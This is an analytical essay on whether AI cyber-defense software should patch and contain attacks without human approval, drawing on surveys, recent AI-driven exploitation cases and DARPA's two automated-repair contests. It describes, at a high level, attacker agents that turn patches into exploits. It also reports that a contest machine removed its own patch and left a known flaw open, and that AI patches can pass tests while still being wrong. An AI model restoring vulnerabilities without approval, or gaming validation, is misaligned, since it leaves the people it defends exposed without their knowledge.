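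In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14 percent of security professionals said that AI in their operations center could act independently, including taking some remediation actions. Another 70 percent said it could act with human approval, and 13 percent said it only made recommendations. THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports that 32 percent of organizations in a survey by Kai allowed automated remediation without approval. Both figures could be right, because Kai asked about automation in vulnerability management and Darktrace asked about AI in the operations center.

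Neither number can mean that all other organizations approve every action, because respondents probably don't count antivirus quarantine as AI acting independently.

People closer to the work report less autonomy. Darktrace found that 18 percent of chief information security officers, but only 9 percent of threat analysts, said their AI could act independently. The company suspects executives overestimate what their organizations have deployed. Help Net Security's *One in three security teams trust AI to act autonomously* describes a similar divide in a survey by the vendor Exabeam, in which front-line analysts reported false positives and a continuing need for supervision.

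In a survey of 70 security leaders and practitioners by the vendor Tines, 64 percent said they used AI for detection and 26 percent for containment, and 91 percent planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. Written rules seem to lag behind these plans. HostingAdvice's *Cyware Survey* reports on a poll of more than 100 professionals at a 2026 security conference by Cyware, another vendor. In that poll, 77 percent wanted AI tools that kept human oversight, but only 32 percent had clear rules for using them.

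The sponsors' interests could bias these numbers in either direction, since a high figure makes autonomy look normal and a low one suggests that customers are falling behind and need to buy something. The answers are also sometimes inconsistent. In Darktrace's survey, 89 percent of respondents said they had good visibility into their AI's reasoning, yet 74 percent were limiting its autonomy until its explanations improved.

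### The factual questions in dispute

People with the same values could still disagree about approval because they expect different answers to these questions.

1. How soon after breaking in do attackers cause serious damage, and how long does an approver take to respond? If the damage usually comes first, requiring approval for containment protects very little.
2. How often is a machine-written patch wrong in a way that tests miss, and how often does a reviewer notice? Review is worth the delay only if reviewers catch a substantial number of bad patches.
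3. How often do automatic containment and blocking hit a harmless target? A low rate on laptops may say little about servers.
4. What have mistaken defensive changes cost, including harm that remained after the systems came back? If a few enormous failures account for most of the loss, a good average record is weak evidence of safety.
5. Does staged rollout expose a bad change before it spreads, and can it do so quickly enough during an attack? If it can, there is much less reason to have a person approve every patch.
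6. Does the software stay within its limits when an attacker feeds it false information? Autonomy within limits offers little protection if an attacker can make the software cross them.
7. Do organizations know their systems well enough to sort actions in advance, and can they reach someone with the authority to decide at night? Where they can't, both approval and autonomy within limits will work worse than their supporters expect.

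## How fast attackers move and where defenders lose time

In some recent cases, attackers or researchers had a working exploit within a day of a flaw's disclosure, while many organizations still take weeks to install the fix. Supporters of human approval point out that little of that delay may come from approval. But containing an attack leaves far less time for approval than patching does.

### An attack program that learned from patches

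Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, describes attack software that turned a patch into an attack without human involvement. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that, two months earlier, the group had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets.

Google's analysts found the software, exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The program, which was connected to several large language models, compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. In the clinic example, such a program would use the new check for digits to work out which page to attack and roughly how. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*,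 describes an excerpt in which exploit_agent examines the access controls of a plugin for WordPress, a common program for building websites.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the server also held data stolen from victims. But it held scripts for guessing passwords and planting remote-control programs too, so the stolen data doesn't prove that exploit_agent's own exploits worked. A comment in a configuration file called the project a "pilot." Google inferred from data about the victims that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

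Google's explanation of the method is also an inference. A patch gives a model a limited amount of code to study, so attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to search for zero-days. Google also complains of a large number of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't."

Attackers were sometimes this fast before anyone found exploit_agent. In December 2025, state-linked groups took only hours to target React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, according to Risky Bulletin's *APTs go after the React2Shell vulnerability within hours*.

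### PaperCut and PHP

PaperCut sells software that manages printers at universities, companies and government offices. On August 27, 2026, it released patches for two flaws and warned that attackers were already exploiting its product (Greig, 2026, *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks*). Researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, then used language models to write working exploits within a day. A mass campaign followed four days after disclosure.

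GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* counts 440 compromised servers in 48 countries. They belonged to 395 organizations (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*), and nearly half of the servers had ties to education (Ticong, 2026, *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*). GreyNoise, which sells lists of addresses to block, believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits.

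Once the attackers had a working exploit, their software compromised 11 organizations in 26 seconds. For patching, the four days between the advisory and the mass campaign matter more, because an organization that installed the fix on Friday would have escaped the campaign unless someone had broken in earlier. But the advisory came out on a Thursday evening, so two of the four days were a weekend.

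On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec told a conference in Dublin that the first reported attempts to exploit them, under the name PHP2Shell, came 19 minutes after disclosure. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), which reported the talk, adds that Amazon had detected an attempt four days before the flaws became public.

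Many people therefore expected mass exploitation. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported a mass attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Perhaps enough sites patched in time, the exploits were unreliable, or some intrusions went unnoticed. TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation had also temporarily limited access to their sites. The 19-minute figure is the time to the first attempt, and an attempt takes an attacker very little effort.

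### What the averages measure

The best-known average *time-to-exploit* comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) explains that Mandiant measures it from the publication of a patch to the first observed exploitation of the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023. It was −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, so on average exploitation came before the patch.

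Fast patching can still help when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws five days after the patch and a fourth 40 days before it. The average is (5 + 5 + 5 − 40)/4, or about −6 days, but fast patching would have helped with three of the four.

The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, instead measures the time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation. According to Coker, its estimated average fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, and it projects one minute for 2027. For 2025, then, the dashboard puts exploitation a week after its starting point, while the other measure puts it a week before, probably because they start from different events and treat zero-days differently. The one-minute figure is an extrapolation, and the endorsers listed on the dashboard's site include several security company founders and executives,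 who stand to gain from alarm.

Both measures record the first known exploitation anywhere, which may come long before an attacker reaches a particular clinic. They also leave out unnoticed exploitation and the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) indicates that attackers exploit only a small share of disclosed flaws. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, as Greig reported in *Google* (2026). Over those eight months, the group counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited, compared with 127 in all of 2025. July and August alone brought more than 20,000 disclosures, so the exploited share over the eight months was well under 1 percent. An organization that could recognize the dangerous flaws in advance would need to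 rush very few patches, but the group could count these flaws only after attackers had exploited them.

No patching process can prevent an attack that comes before the patch. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. According to an article reposted on longform.social, VulnCheck, which tracks exploitation, linked 39 flaws to ransomware attacks in 2025, and attackers had exploited more than half of them as zero-days. Dropping approval would not have stopped the first attackers, though quick patching can still stop later ones, as it could have at PaperCut's customers.

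### Where the weeks go

A defender has to learn of a flaw, find the affected machines, test the patch, get approval, wait for a time when the machines can restart, and install it. Each step can take longer than it sounds. August's disclosures averaged about 346 a day, and defenders have to pick out the few that affect their own software. *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that PaperCut released its patch before the flaw had a CVE identifier, the standard catalog number for a known vulnerability. A scanner that relies on that number could have missed the flaw at first.

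In xm4ch1ne's figures, organizations take an average of about 48 to 76 days to fix critical flaws in web applications and APIs, with no improvement projected for 2026. If approval took one of the 48 days, removing it would cut the total by about 2 percent. But the averages don't show how long each step took, and some of the delay could come from approvals that sat in a queue for weeks.

Official deadlines are shorter but still slow compared with the attacks. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix newer flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities within two weeks by default. The two weeks start when CISA lists a flaw, after someone has already exploited it. CISA can set a shorter limit, and in July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment. A one-day limit leaves time for a person to approve the patch, but not to wait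 for a monthly maintenance window.

A hypothetical university that runs PaperCut shows how the steps interact. The advisory appears on Thursday at 6 p.m. Staff read it at 9 a.m. on Friday, find the affected servers by 3 p.m., and finish testing at noon on Monday because nobody works on the weekend. A manager approves the patch at 4 p.m. that day. The university restarts servers only on Wednesday nights, so installation runs from 10 to 11 p.m. on Wednesday.

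Suppose the university could instead buy software that reads the advisory immediately, then takes one hour to find the servers, two hours to test the patch and one hour to install it.

| Process | Patch in place | Hours after the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do the work, with approval | Wednesday, 11 p.m. | 149 |
| Staff do the work, without approval | Wednesday, 11 p.m. | 149 |
| Staff do the work, without approval or a maintenance window | Monday, 1 p.m. | 91 |
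| Software does the work, and a manager approves at 9 a.m. on Friday | Friday, 10 a.m. | 16 |
| Software does the work, without approval | Thursday, 10 p.m. | 4 |

Dropping only the approval step from the university's present process would save no time, because the patch would still wait for Wednesday night's maintenance window. Dropping the window as well would save 58 hours and get the patch in shortly before the mass campaign, which began about 96 hours after the advisory. It would also mean a restart at midday on Monday and less time to notice a fix that would cause an outage.

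Approval becomes the largest delay only after software has taken over the other steps. It then accounts for 12 of the 16 hours, nearly all spent waiting for the manager to come to work. If an on-call engineer gave approval in half an hour, the total would fall to four and a half hours. Both the 16-hour and the four-and-a-half-hour process would finish before the mass campaign, but not before the first attempts on PHP.

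The case for installing patches without approval is weak for an organization that takes weeks to patch, and gets stronger as the organization automates everything else. Most hospitals and universities could gain far more from a better inventory of their machines and permission to restart them on short notice.

### Minutes inside the network

Containment has to happen much faster. Riley reports that one intruder in the PaperCut campaign went from a first foothold to domain administrator within minutes. A domain administrator account controls nearly every Windows machine on a network, so isolating the print server after that would not have contained the attack.

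The usual measure of attacker speed is average *breakout time*, published by the security company CrowdStrike. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. The average covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, so it leaves out organizations that nobody was monitoring. It also leaves out attacks that defenders stopped on the first machine, because those have no breakout time.

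Some attacks take hours to do their damage. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attack in which AI agents broke into a cloud system and then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. Defenders could have interrupted it if they had responded within an hour, but probably not if they had waited until morning.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a largely volunteer organization that warns others about security flaws, was attacked in September 2026. After the break-in, AI agents carried out the attack without a person directing them. According to Symantec's analysis, which Coker reports, the institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, began responding 19 hours later and needed another nine hours to contain it.

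Software that isolated the affected machines on detection could have contained the attack 28 hours sooner. An analyst on duty who approved the isolation in ten minutes would have saved nearly as much time. Most of the delay came from the 19 hours before anyone responded, and Symantec's figures don't show whether anyone was waiting for approval.

The remaining ten minutes may still matter. Detection at minute 19 and approval at minute 29 would put containment exactly at CrowdStrike's average breakout time, when many intruders would already have moved to other systems. The threshold rule's *L* is large here even with an attentive analyst, and larger at night. Rapid7 (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of the vulnerabilities exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no action by a user, so attacks on them don't have to wait for an employee to open an attachment during office hours.

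Fast attacks can also be easier to recognize. According to Markovic, Google says today's attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code. These traces should raise *q*, the probability that an alert is real, for the attacks that leave the least time for approval. Google expects defenders to lose this advantage as attack tools improve.

### Stopping the attack without the patch

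O'Brien responded to the Zero Day Clock's projection by asking, "Once you get to a minute, what can you do realistically?" He thinks organizations "can't patch their way out of AI." He wants them to assume that an exploit will succeed, and to measure how quickly they can mitigate an attack instead of how quickly they patch.

His question is a problem for supporters of both autonomous patching and human approval. If attackers needed only a minute, even the four-hour process in the table would finish 239 minutes too late. A machine can't test a patch and restart a busy server in a minute, and skipping the tests would risk giving every customer a faulty fix. Exploitation that fast is therefore an argument for defenses that are already in place when the flaw becomes known.

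O'Brien's list includes allowing only approved programs to run, giving every AI agent and access token as few permissions as possible, blocking suspicious behavior, and inspecting data before it leaves a machine. An exploit for the clinic's booking page might still work, but the attacker couldn't start an encryption program or send out the patient list. These measures can also help against zero-days because they don't depend on knowing which flaw the attacker will use.

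These measures also involve a lot of automatic action. Software blocks unknown programs without anyone approving each decision, and a blocked program may be one a doctor needs. People set the rules in advance and have time to test them, which is much easier than judging a patch during an attack. Symantec sells products that provide several of these protections, so O'Brien has a commercial interest in the advice, although much of it is standard practice.

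Some mitigations need no new product. PaperCut told customers to take their servers off the public internet immediately and restrict web access to trusted addresses. The invented university could do that at about 9:30 on Friday morning, more than five days before it installs the patch. People off campus might be unable to print over the weekend, but staff could easily reverse the change. The university would still need the patch, because an intruder already on the campus network could reach the server.

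The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that AI-assisted attacks call for very different defenses. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Google's analysts found that intruders still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

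This is the best evidence that the recent attacks don't justify removing people from every decision. Speed still matters, since prompt patching is part of good practice and many organizations don't manage it. The agency's conclusion also covers only the attacks it knew about. But a clinic that keeps its booking server's administration page off the internet, requires a second login step and limits what the receptionist's account can reach would block many attacks before anyone had to approve a patch or response.

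## What DARPA's two contests showed about repair without people

An organization that automates every other step of patching still has to decide whether software may install its own patches. DARPA has run two contests in which machines repaired software and people could not intervene. In 2016, the machines installed patches in programs written for the contest, and five of the seven probably scored lower than they would have by doing nothing. In 2025, the machines patched real software, but they sent the patches to a scoring server rather than installing them on working systems.

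### The 2016 game

In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, each of the seven machines defended its own copies of the same programs. DARPA supplied 82 sets of programs. About 15 sets were in play at a time, and the final ran for 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. The programs ran on an operating system made for the contest, which offered only seven basic functions and could not store files.

In any round, a machine could submit a patched program, an exploit to use on its rivals, or a rule for filtering network traffic. All of these went through a referee, which mixed the attacks with ordinary requests to check that the programs still worked. For each set of programs in each round, the score was

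score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, describes the three factors. The team built Mechanical Phish, which finished third.

- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1. It fell if a patch broke a function, slowed the program or made it use more memory.
- **Security** was 2 if no rival exploited the program that round, and 1 if at least one did.
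- **Evaluation** ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the machine's own exploit worked against. Hitting two of the six gave 1.33.

A machine could earn at most 1 × 2 × 2 × 100, or 400 points. Availability counted toward the score so that machines couldn't win by switching everything off, since a program that does nothing is perfectly secure.

A machine that submitted a patch scored 0 for availability on that program for one round, much as a real server goes down for a restart. Its rivals could also download the patched program and look for a way around the fix.

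### When a patch was worth installing

These rules show when patching raised a team's score. Let *q* now be the chance that some rival exploits an unpatched program in a given round, and *a* the program's availability after patching. Assume the unpatched program has an availability of 1 and the patch stops every exploit. The evaluation factor, *e*, is the same either way.

Without the patch, the expected score is 100*e* × [*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 2], which simplifies to 100*e*(2 − *q*). With the patch it is 100*e* × 2*a*. Patching is therefore better when 2*a* > 2 − *q*, or

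*a* > 1 − *q*/2

If an attack was certain, a patch was worth installing even if it cut the program's availability by almost half. If the chance of an attack was 10 percent, the patch had to preserve more than 95 percent of availability, and if nobody was going to attack, no patch was worth any loss.

The round of downtime made patching harder to justify. Over *n* rounds, a program with even a flawless patch had an average availability of only (*n* − 1)/*n*, so patching was worthwhile only when *n* was greater than 2/*q*, where *q* is the chance of attack. At a 10 percent chance, a program had to be in play for more than 20 rounds, but the average was about 17.

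The winning machine, Mayhem, took this trade-off into account. Brumley, whose company ForAllSecure built Mayhem, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that if a patch added more than 5 percent overhead, running the original buggy program might be better unless someone seemed to be attacking it. According to Team Shellphish, Mayhem patched only 10 programs.

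### A machine that did nothing

Mayhem won with 270,042 points, ahead of Xandra with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish with 254,452. A later analysis of DARPA's score files calculated what a machine would have earned if it had never patched or attacked anything. For each program in each round, it gave this machine 100 points if some team had a working exploit and 200 if none did. The total was 258,500, which would have taken third place and its $750,000 prize.

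The analyst could not audit all the scores and so assumed that DARPA had scored each round as published. The analyst also cautioned that 258,500 may be too high, because a team might have launched an exploit only after all its rivals had patched. The files would show that exploit as a failure, even though it would have worked on an unpatched machine.

Team Shellphish made its own estimate of how a machine that did nothing would have scored, counting a program as exploited in every round after the first successful attack on any team. The machine would have scored 255,678 and also come third, by a small margin.

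The do-nothing machine's exact placing depends partly on luck, because availability readings differed between teams even for identical, unpatched programs. The averages ranged from 0.9985 for the luckiest team to 0.9824 for Shellphish. If the do-nothing machine had been as unlucky as Shellphish throughout, its score would have fallen from 258,500 points to about 253,950, just below Mechanical Phish. It would still have finished ahead of four machines that found flaws, wrote exploits and installed patches all day.

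Doing nothing scored well mainly because attacks were rare. Machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 program sets, according to Chris Eagle's summary of the contest data, quoted in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017). DARPA scored program sets 1,422 times in all, so a machine that did nothing and was never exploited would have earned 284,400 points. The imaginary do-nothing machine fell 25,900 points short of that, which means that some rival had a working exploit in 259 cases, making *q* 18 percent. At that rate, patches had to preserve about 91 percent of availability on average, including the round of downtime, to match doing nothing.

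Patching all 82 sets once would have lost up to 16,400 points to downtime and saved at most 25,900, so patching everything could gain only about 9,500 points even with perfect patches. Patching only the 20 sets that came under attack would have lost about 4,000, but a machine had no sure way to predict which 20 they would be.

### What bad patches cost

Mechanical Phish patched nearly every program. Its builders expected rivals to exploit about 70 percent of the programs, and their tests before the final had found that patches broke or badly slowed a program less than 2 percent of the time, so they stopped checking how patches affected function and speed. In the final, Mechanical Phish patched 78 programs and had to withdraw the patches for 17 of them (22 percent), 10 because the program broke and 7 because it ran too slowly. That rate was more than ten times the one in the team's own tests.

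The Mechanical Phish team estimates that it lost around 17,000 points just from the downtime after its submissions. Part of the loss came from a timing bug that made the system submit different patches for the same program in different rounds, taking the program down again each time.

After Mechanical Phish patched a program in round 39, the performance readings of all its other patched programs dropped sharply, though the new patch had nothing to do with them. The machine then withdrew all of those other patches, which caused more downtime and brought the flaws back. Its score fell from 2,792 points in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40. Team Shellphish blames interference in DARPA's measurements and reports that two other teams had similar trouble. If the team is right, the machine may have removed working patches because of a bad reading.

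Rubeus, the Raytheon team's machine, also slowed itself down with a patch. According to Computerworld, the patch used so much processor time that other services on the same server performed worse. Rubeus later removed the patch and left the flaw open, apparently because it was losing more points for poor availability than it would for the flaw. This may well have been correct under the contest's rules, but on a hospital's server it would mean that software had restored a known vulnerability without human approval.

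Mayhem won even though it was disabled for most of the last 30 rounds, according to Computerworld. Team Shellphish notes that Mayhem's last successful attack came in round 49. Mayhem's early lead was large enough to hold, and an idle machine kept earning 200 points for every program that nobody exploited.

Team Shellphish recalculated its own result under other policies.

| Policy for Mechanical Phish | Points | Place |
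|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch, but keep attacking | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a program only after attacking rivals through it | 271,506 | 1st |

The last policy works because a machine's own exploit is evidence that the flaw is real and that others can find it, so *q* is higher for those programs. In the simulations, the machine would have won the contest with the same patches if it had chosen better when to install them. But the team ran these simulations after seeing the results, and the other teams could also have improved their choices in hindsight.

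Patching's low value in the contest also depends on how DARPA scored the two kinds of harm. A team lost half of a round's points to a successful exploit and all of them to downtime. If an exploit had also taken all the points, the condition would have been *a* > 1 − *q*, and patches would have needed to preserve only 82 percent of availability instead of 91. A clinic whose patient records could leak permanently might give exploits even more weight.

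In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker called the contest "clear proof of principle" for defense at machine speed and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight. That is fair for finding and patching flaws, since the machines had never seen these programs. The evidence on choosing when to install a patch is much less encouraging. Brumley reports that Mayhem then finished last of 15 in a contest against human teams, though it beat some of them for part of the time.

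### The 2025 contest

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge also had seven teams, out of 42 that entered the semifinal. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the final using the teams' code and the organizers' database. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, and each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for large language models.

The organizers built 53 challenge projects from open-source software, including Wireshark, which inspects network traffic, and several programs used in health care. Most of the planted flaws were new but modeled on old ones, so that the language models couldn't just reproduce answers from their training data. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole program in some challenges and six hours to examine a recent code change in others.

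The organizers supplied 48 of the projects with *harnesses*, small programs that feed inputs into one part of the software. The other five had none and were not scored. Harnesses allow *fuzzing*, in which a tool tries huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes the software crash. An input that caused a crash or other abnormal behavior could serve as the proof of vulnerability.

A proof earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, because a patch saves developers more work. Correctly judging whether a scanning tool's warning was real earned up to 1 point. A system could also earn up to 7 points for correctly grouping a proof, a patch and a warning that concerned the same flaw, but it received a penalty instead if any link was wrong.

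Speed mattered too. Points for a proof, patch or judgment fell steadily to half their value by the deadline, according to the multiplier

0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

For example, a patch submitted three hours into a 12-hour challenge earned 6 × (0.5 + 9/24), or 5.25 points.

The organizers also multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. This was a lenient penalty, since a system with 90 percent accuracy lost almost nothing and one with 50 percent accuracy lost only about 6 percent. A patch that fixed the flaw but failed the organizers' tests of the software's normal functions scored nothing and did not count against accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain that the systems might not have had all those tests, and a project's own automatic checks could catch such a patch. This rule is reasonable when a maintainer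 will see the patch next, but it does less to discourage patches that break the software than the 2016 rules did.

### The repair loop

All seven systems repaired software in roughly the same way. Suppose an image viewer crashes when it opens a file with a 300-character title, because it copies the title into a space meant for 256 characters.

1. **Find the root cause.** A language model reads the crash report and searches the code. The crash happens where the program copies the title, but the real mistake may be in an earlier function that should have rejected the file. Four of the seven systems made this a separate step, and the others left it to the model that wrote the patch.
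2. **Generate a patch.** The model writes a change to the code, such as a check on the title's length. Team Atlanta's system had eight different patching agents, on the theory that each would succeed in different cases.
3. **Validate it.** The system rebuilds the program, runs the proof again to see whether it still causes a crash, and usually runs the project's own tests. Some systems also asked a language model to judge the patch, or fuzzed the patched program for a short time.
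4. **Try again if it fails.** The error messages go back to the model, which looks for a different cause or writes a different patch.
5. **Remove duplicates.** Ten crashing files may all exploit the same missing check. Four systems looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop every proof they had, since surplus patches lowered their accuracy.
6. **Submit.** The system sends the patch to the organizers, who test it against the proofs from all the teams as well as their own.

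Validation takes the place of the maintainer's approval here, although manual reviews later found that some plausible patches were wrong.

Three systems sometimes wrote patches for suspected flaws that they could not prove. This can fix a flaw that is easy to see in the code but hard to trigger, though the system has no crash to test the patch against. All three held these patches back until later in the challenge, and one also first checked how well its patches for proven flaws had done.

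### What the systems found and fixed

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the same results. Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave these as 77 and 61 percent of 70 planted flaws. The organizers later determined that there had been only 63, which raised the figures to 86 and 68 percent. DARPA describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80 percent of the flaws they found.

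The totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems found or patched it. No single system did this well, so a company running only one should expect it to find and patch fewer flaws.

At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. Much of the improvement is probably real, but the rules also changed. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only if it had itself proved that the flaw existed, which held back systems that were better at repair than at discovery.

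The average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. That average excludes flaws the systems failed to patch and any time for review or installation.

Carney's slides define the $152 that DARPA quotes as the cost of one successful task, which could be not only a patch but also a proof, a judgment on a warning or a group of these. The seven systems spent about $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched and the 11 patches for real flaws that DARPA announced. Much of that money paid for several systems to work on the same flaws, so one good system might cost less. Even $6,600 could be cheap for fixing a serious flaw in widely used software.

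The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these in August 2025, one of which the software's maintainers had already found and patched independently. The count was provisional. According to the slides, more information would follow once the maintainers had been told. All 11 announced patches were for Java programs, and none were for C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in 10 projects and found that the systems had patched 12 of those flaws.

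### Why the most stable system won

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, mainly because its system kept working. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases, and several rival systems failed partway through. The table gives the scores from Zhang and colleagues' study.

| Team | Final score | Points for patches | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 171.0 | Failed on all challenges from one Java project |
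| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 100.9 | No activity after phase 3 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 101.6 | No activity after phase 4, and 16.3 points lost for inaccuracy |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 68.8 | 13.5 points lost for inaccuracy |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 54.3 | A configuration error |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 14.2 | A bug in the code that submitted patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 4.9 | Crashed after using up its computing resources |

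Team Atlanta was already ahead late in phase 2, but it gained most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points for proofs than anyone except Team Atlanta, but finished sixth because its system couldn't submit its patches properly. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

Many of the flaws that the stopped systems missed were not hard. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzing tool on the challenges, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They also gave proofs of the flaws in advance to two simple AI patching agents, which correctly patched 31 and 33. They conclude that a system that reliably did only these basic things would have placed in the top three.

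The advanced methods did help. The contest systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzing tool missed, many of them in Java. But ordinary practical problems seriously hampered the teams. Wireshark has almost five million lines of code, and building it used up much of the 30 minutes that Team Atlanta's system allowed for patching each flaw. One of the system's patching agents could fix a certain Wireshark flaw in the laboratory but never fixed it in the contest.

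A crash matters less outside a contest, where an engineer could notice it and restart the system. That engineer would supervise the system without approving its patches. An organization could therefore stop requiring approval and still need someone on duty, at least with systems like those of 2025.

### What neither contest tested

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes the aim of the 2016 contest as building machines that would write patches and deploy them "on a network in real time." The machines did that, and lost points when a patch broke something. But the programs they defended stored no files, had no users except the referee and the rival machines, and did not have to work with years of old data. A bad patch could not corrupt a clinic's appointments, and a machine could always restore the original program and lose only points.

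The 2025 contest used software that people depend on, but only copies of its code. The competing systems didn't have to restart a hospital's server, check whether another program relied on the old behavior, or choose between patching at noon and waiting until midnight. They also didn't have to notice damage after installing a patch and roll the patch back. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million in prizes for teams that brought the technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

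The 2025 contest also left out some harder parts of repair. Zhang and colleagues note that the systems did not have to write their own harnesses or handle arbitrary build systems, and that, unlike in 2016, rivals could not attack one another's patches. The challenges covered only C and Java software and favored flaws with a clear symptom, such as a crash or a file written outside its permitted folder. A rule that wrongly lets every receptionist open every patient's appointments might produce no symptom that a harness could detect.

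Neither contest compared machines working alone with machines whose patches a person had to approve. A reviewer might have caught many of the 17 patches that Mechanical Phish withdrew, or might have approved most of them after a delay longer than the five-minute rounds. The contests therefore can't show how much harm approval would prevent or how much delay it would add, even for the programs they used.

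## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

In the 2025 contest, automatic checks replaced a maintainer's approval. These checks cover only some of the ways people use a program, so a patch can pass them all and still leave the flaw open or break something else.

### How a wrong patch passes

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the one the programmers expect. Suppose a function takes two whole numbers from 0 to 999 and returns yes or no. It has a million possible inputs, so 50 tests leave 999,950 of them unchecked. This means 2 to the power of 999,950 different functions would pass, and only one of them is right. Most of the others are absurd, but some are the right function with a single mistake.

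The invented code below, for the clinic's booking page, contains a flaw of this kind. The doctor has 20 slots a day.

```
free = 20

def book():
    if free > 0:
        bookings.add(new_number())
        free = free - 1

def cancel(number):
    bookings.discard(number)     # does nothing if there is no such booking
    free = free + 1

def show_free_slots():
    for i in range(free):
        draw(slots[i])           # crashes if free is above 20
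```

A visitor can cancel a booking that doesn't exist. On an empty day, one such request raises `free` to 21. When somebody next opens the page, the last line looks for a 21st slot and the program crashes.

The crash report points to the last line, so a repair tool might change the loop just above it:

```
    for i in range(min(free, 20)):
```

The page no longer reads past the 20th slot, so the attacker's request no longer causes a crash. Every test that books, cancels and views appointments still passes. But the count is still wrong, so if an attacker cancels five made-up bookings on a full day, the program will accept five more patients than the doctor can see.

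A better patch changes `cancel`, where the count goes wrong:

```
    if number in bookings:
        bookings.discard(number)
        free = free + 1
```

A test that cancels a nonexistent booking and checks that `free` stays the same would distinguish the two patches. Nobody had written that test, probably for the same reason nobody had noticed the flaw.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, describe a case from PHP. Its `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on certain mixtures of types. PHP's developers fixed this by sending mixed inputs to the code that handles numbers. An AI tool instead made the function report an error unless both endpoints were text. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But `range(9.9, '0')` is supposed to count down from 9.9 to 0.9, and with the AI's patch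 it fails. If that patch had been released as a security update, it would have broken any website that relied on this behavior.

### The first repair tools

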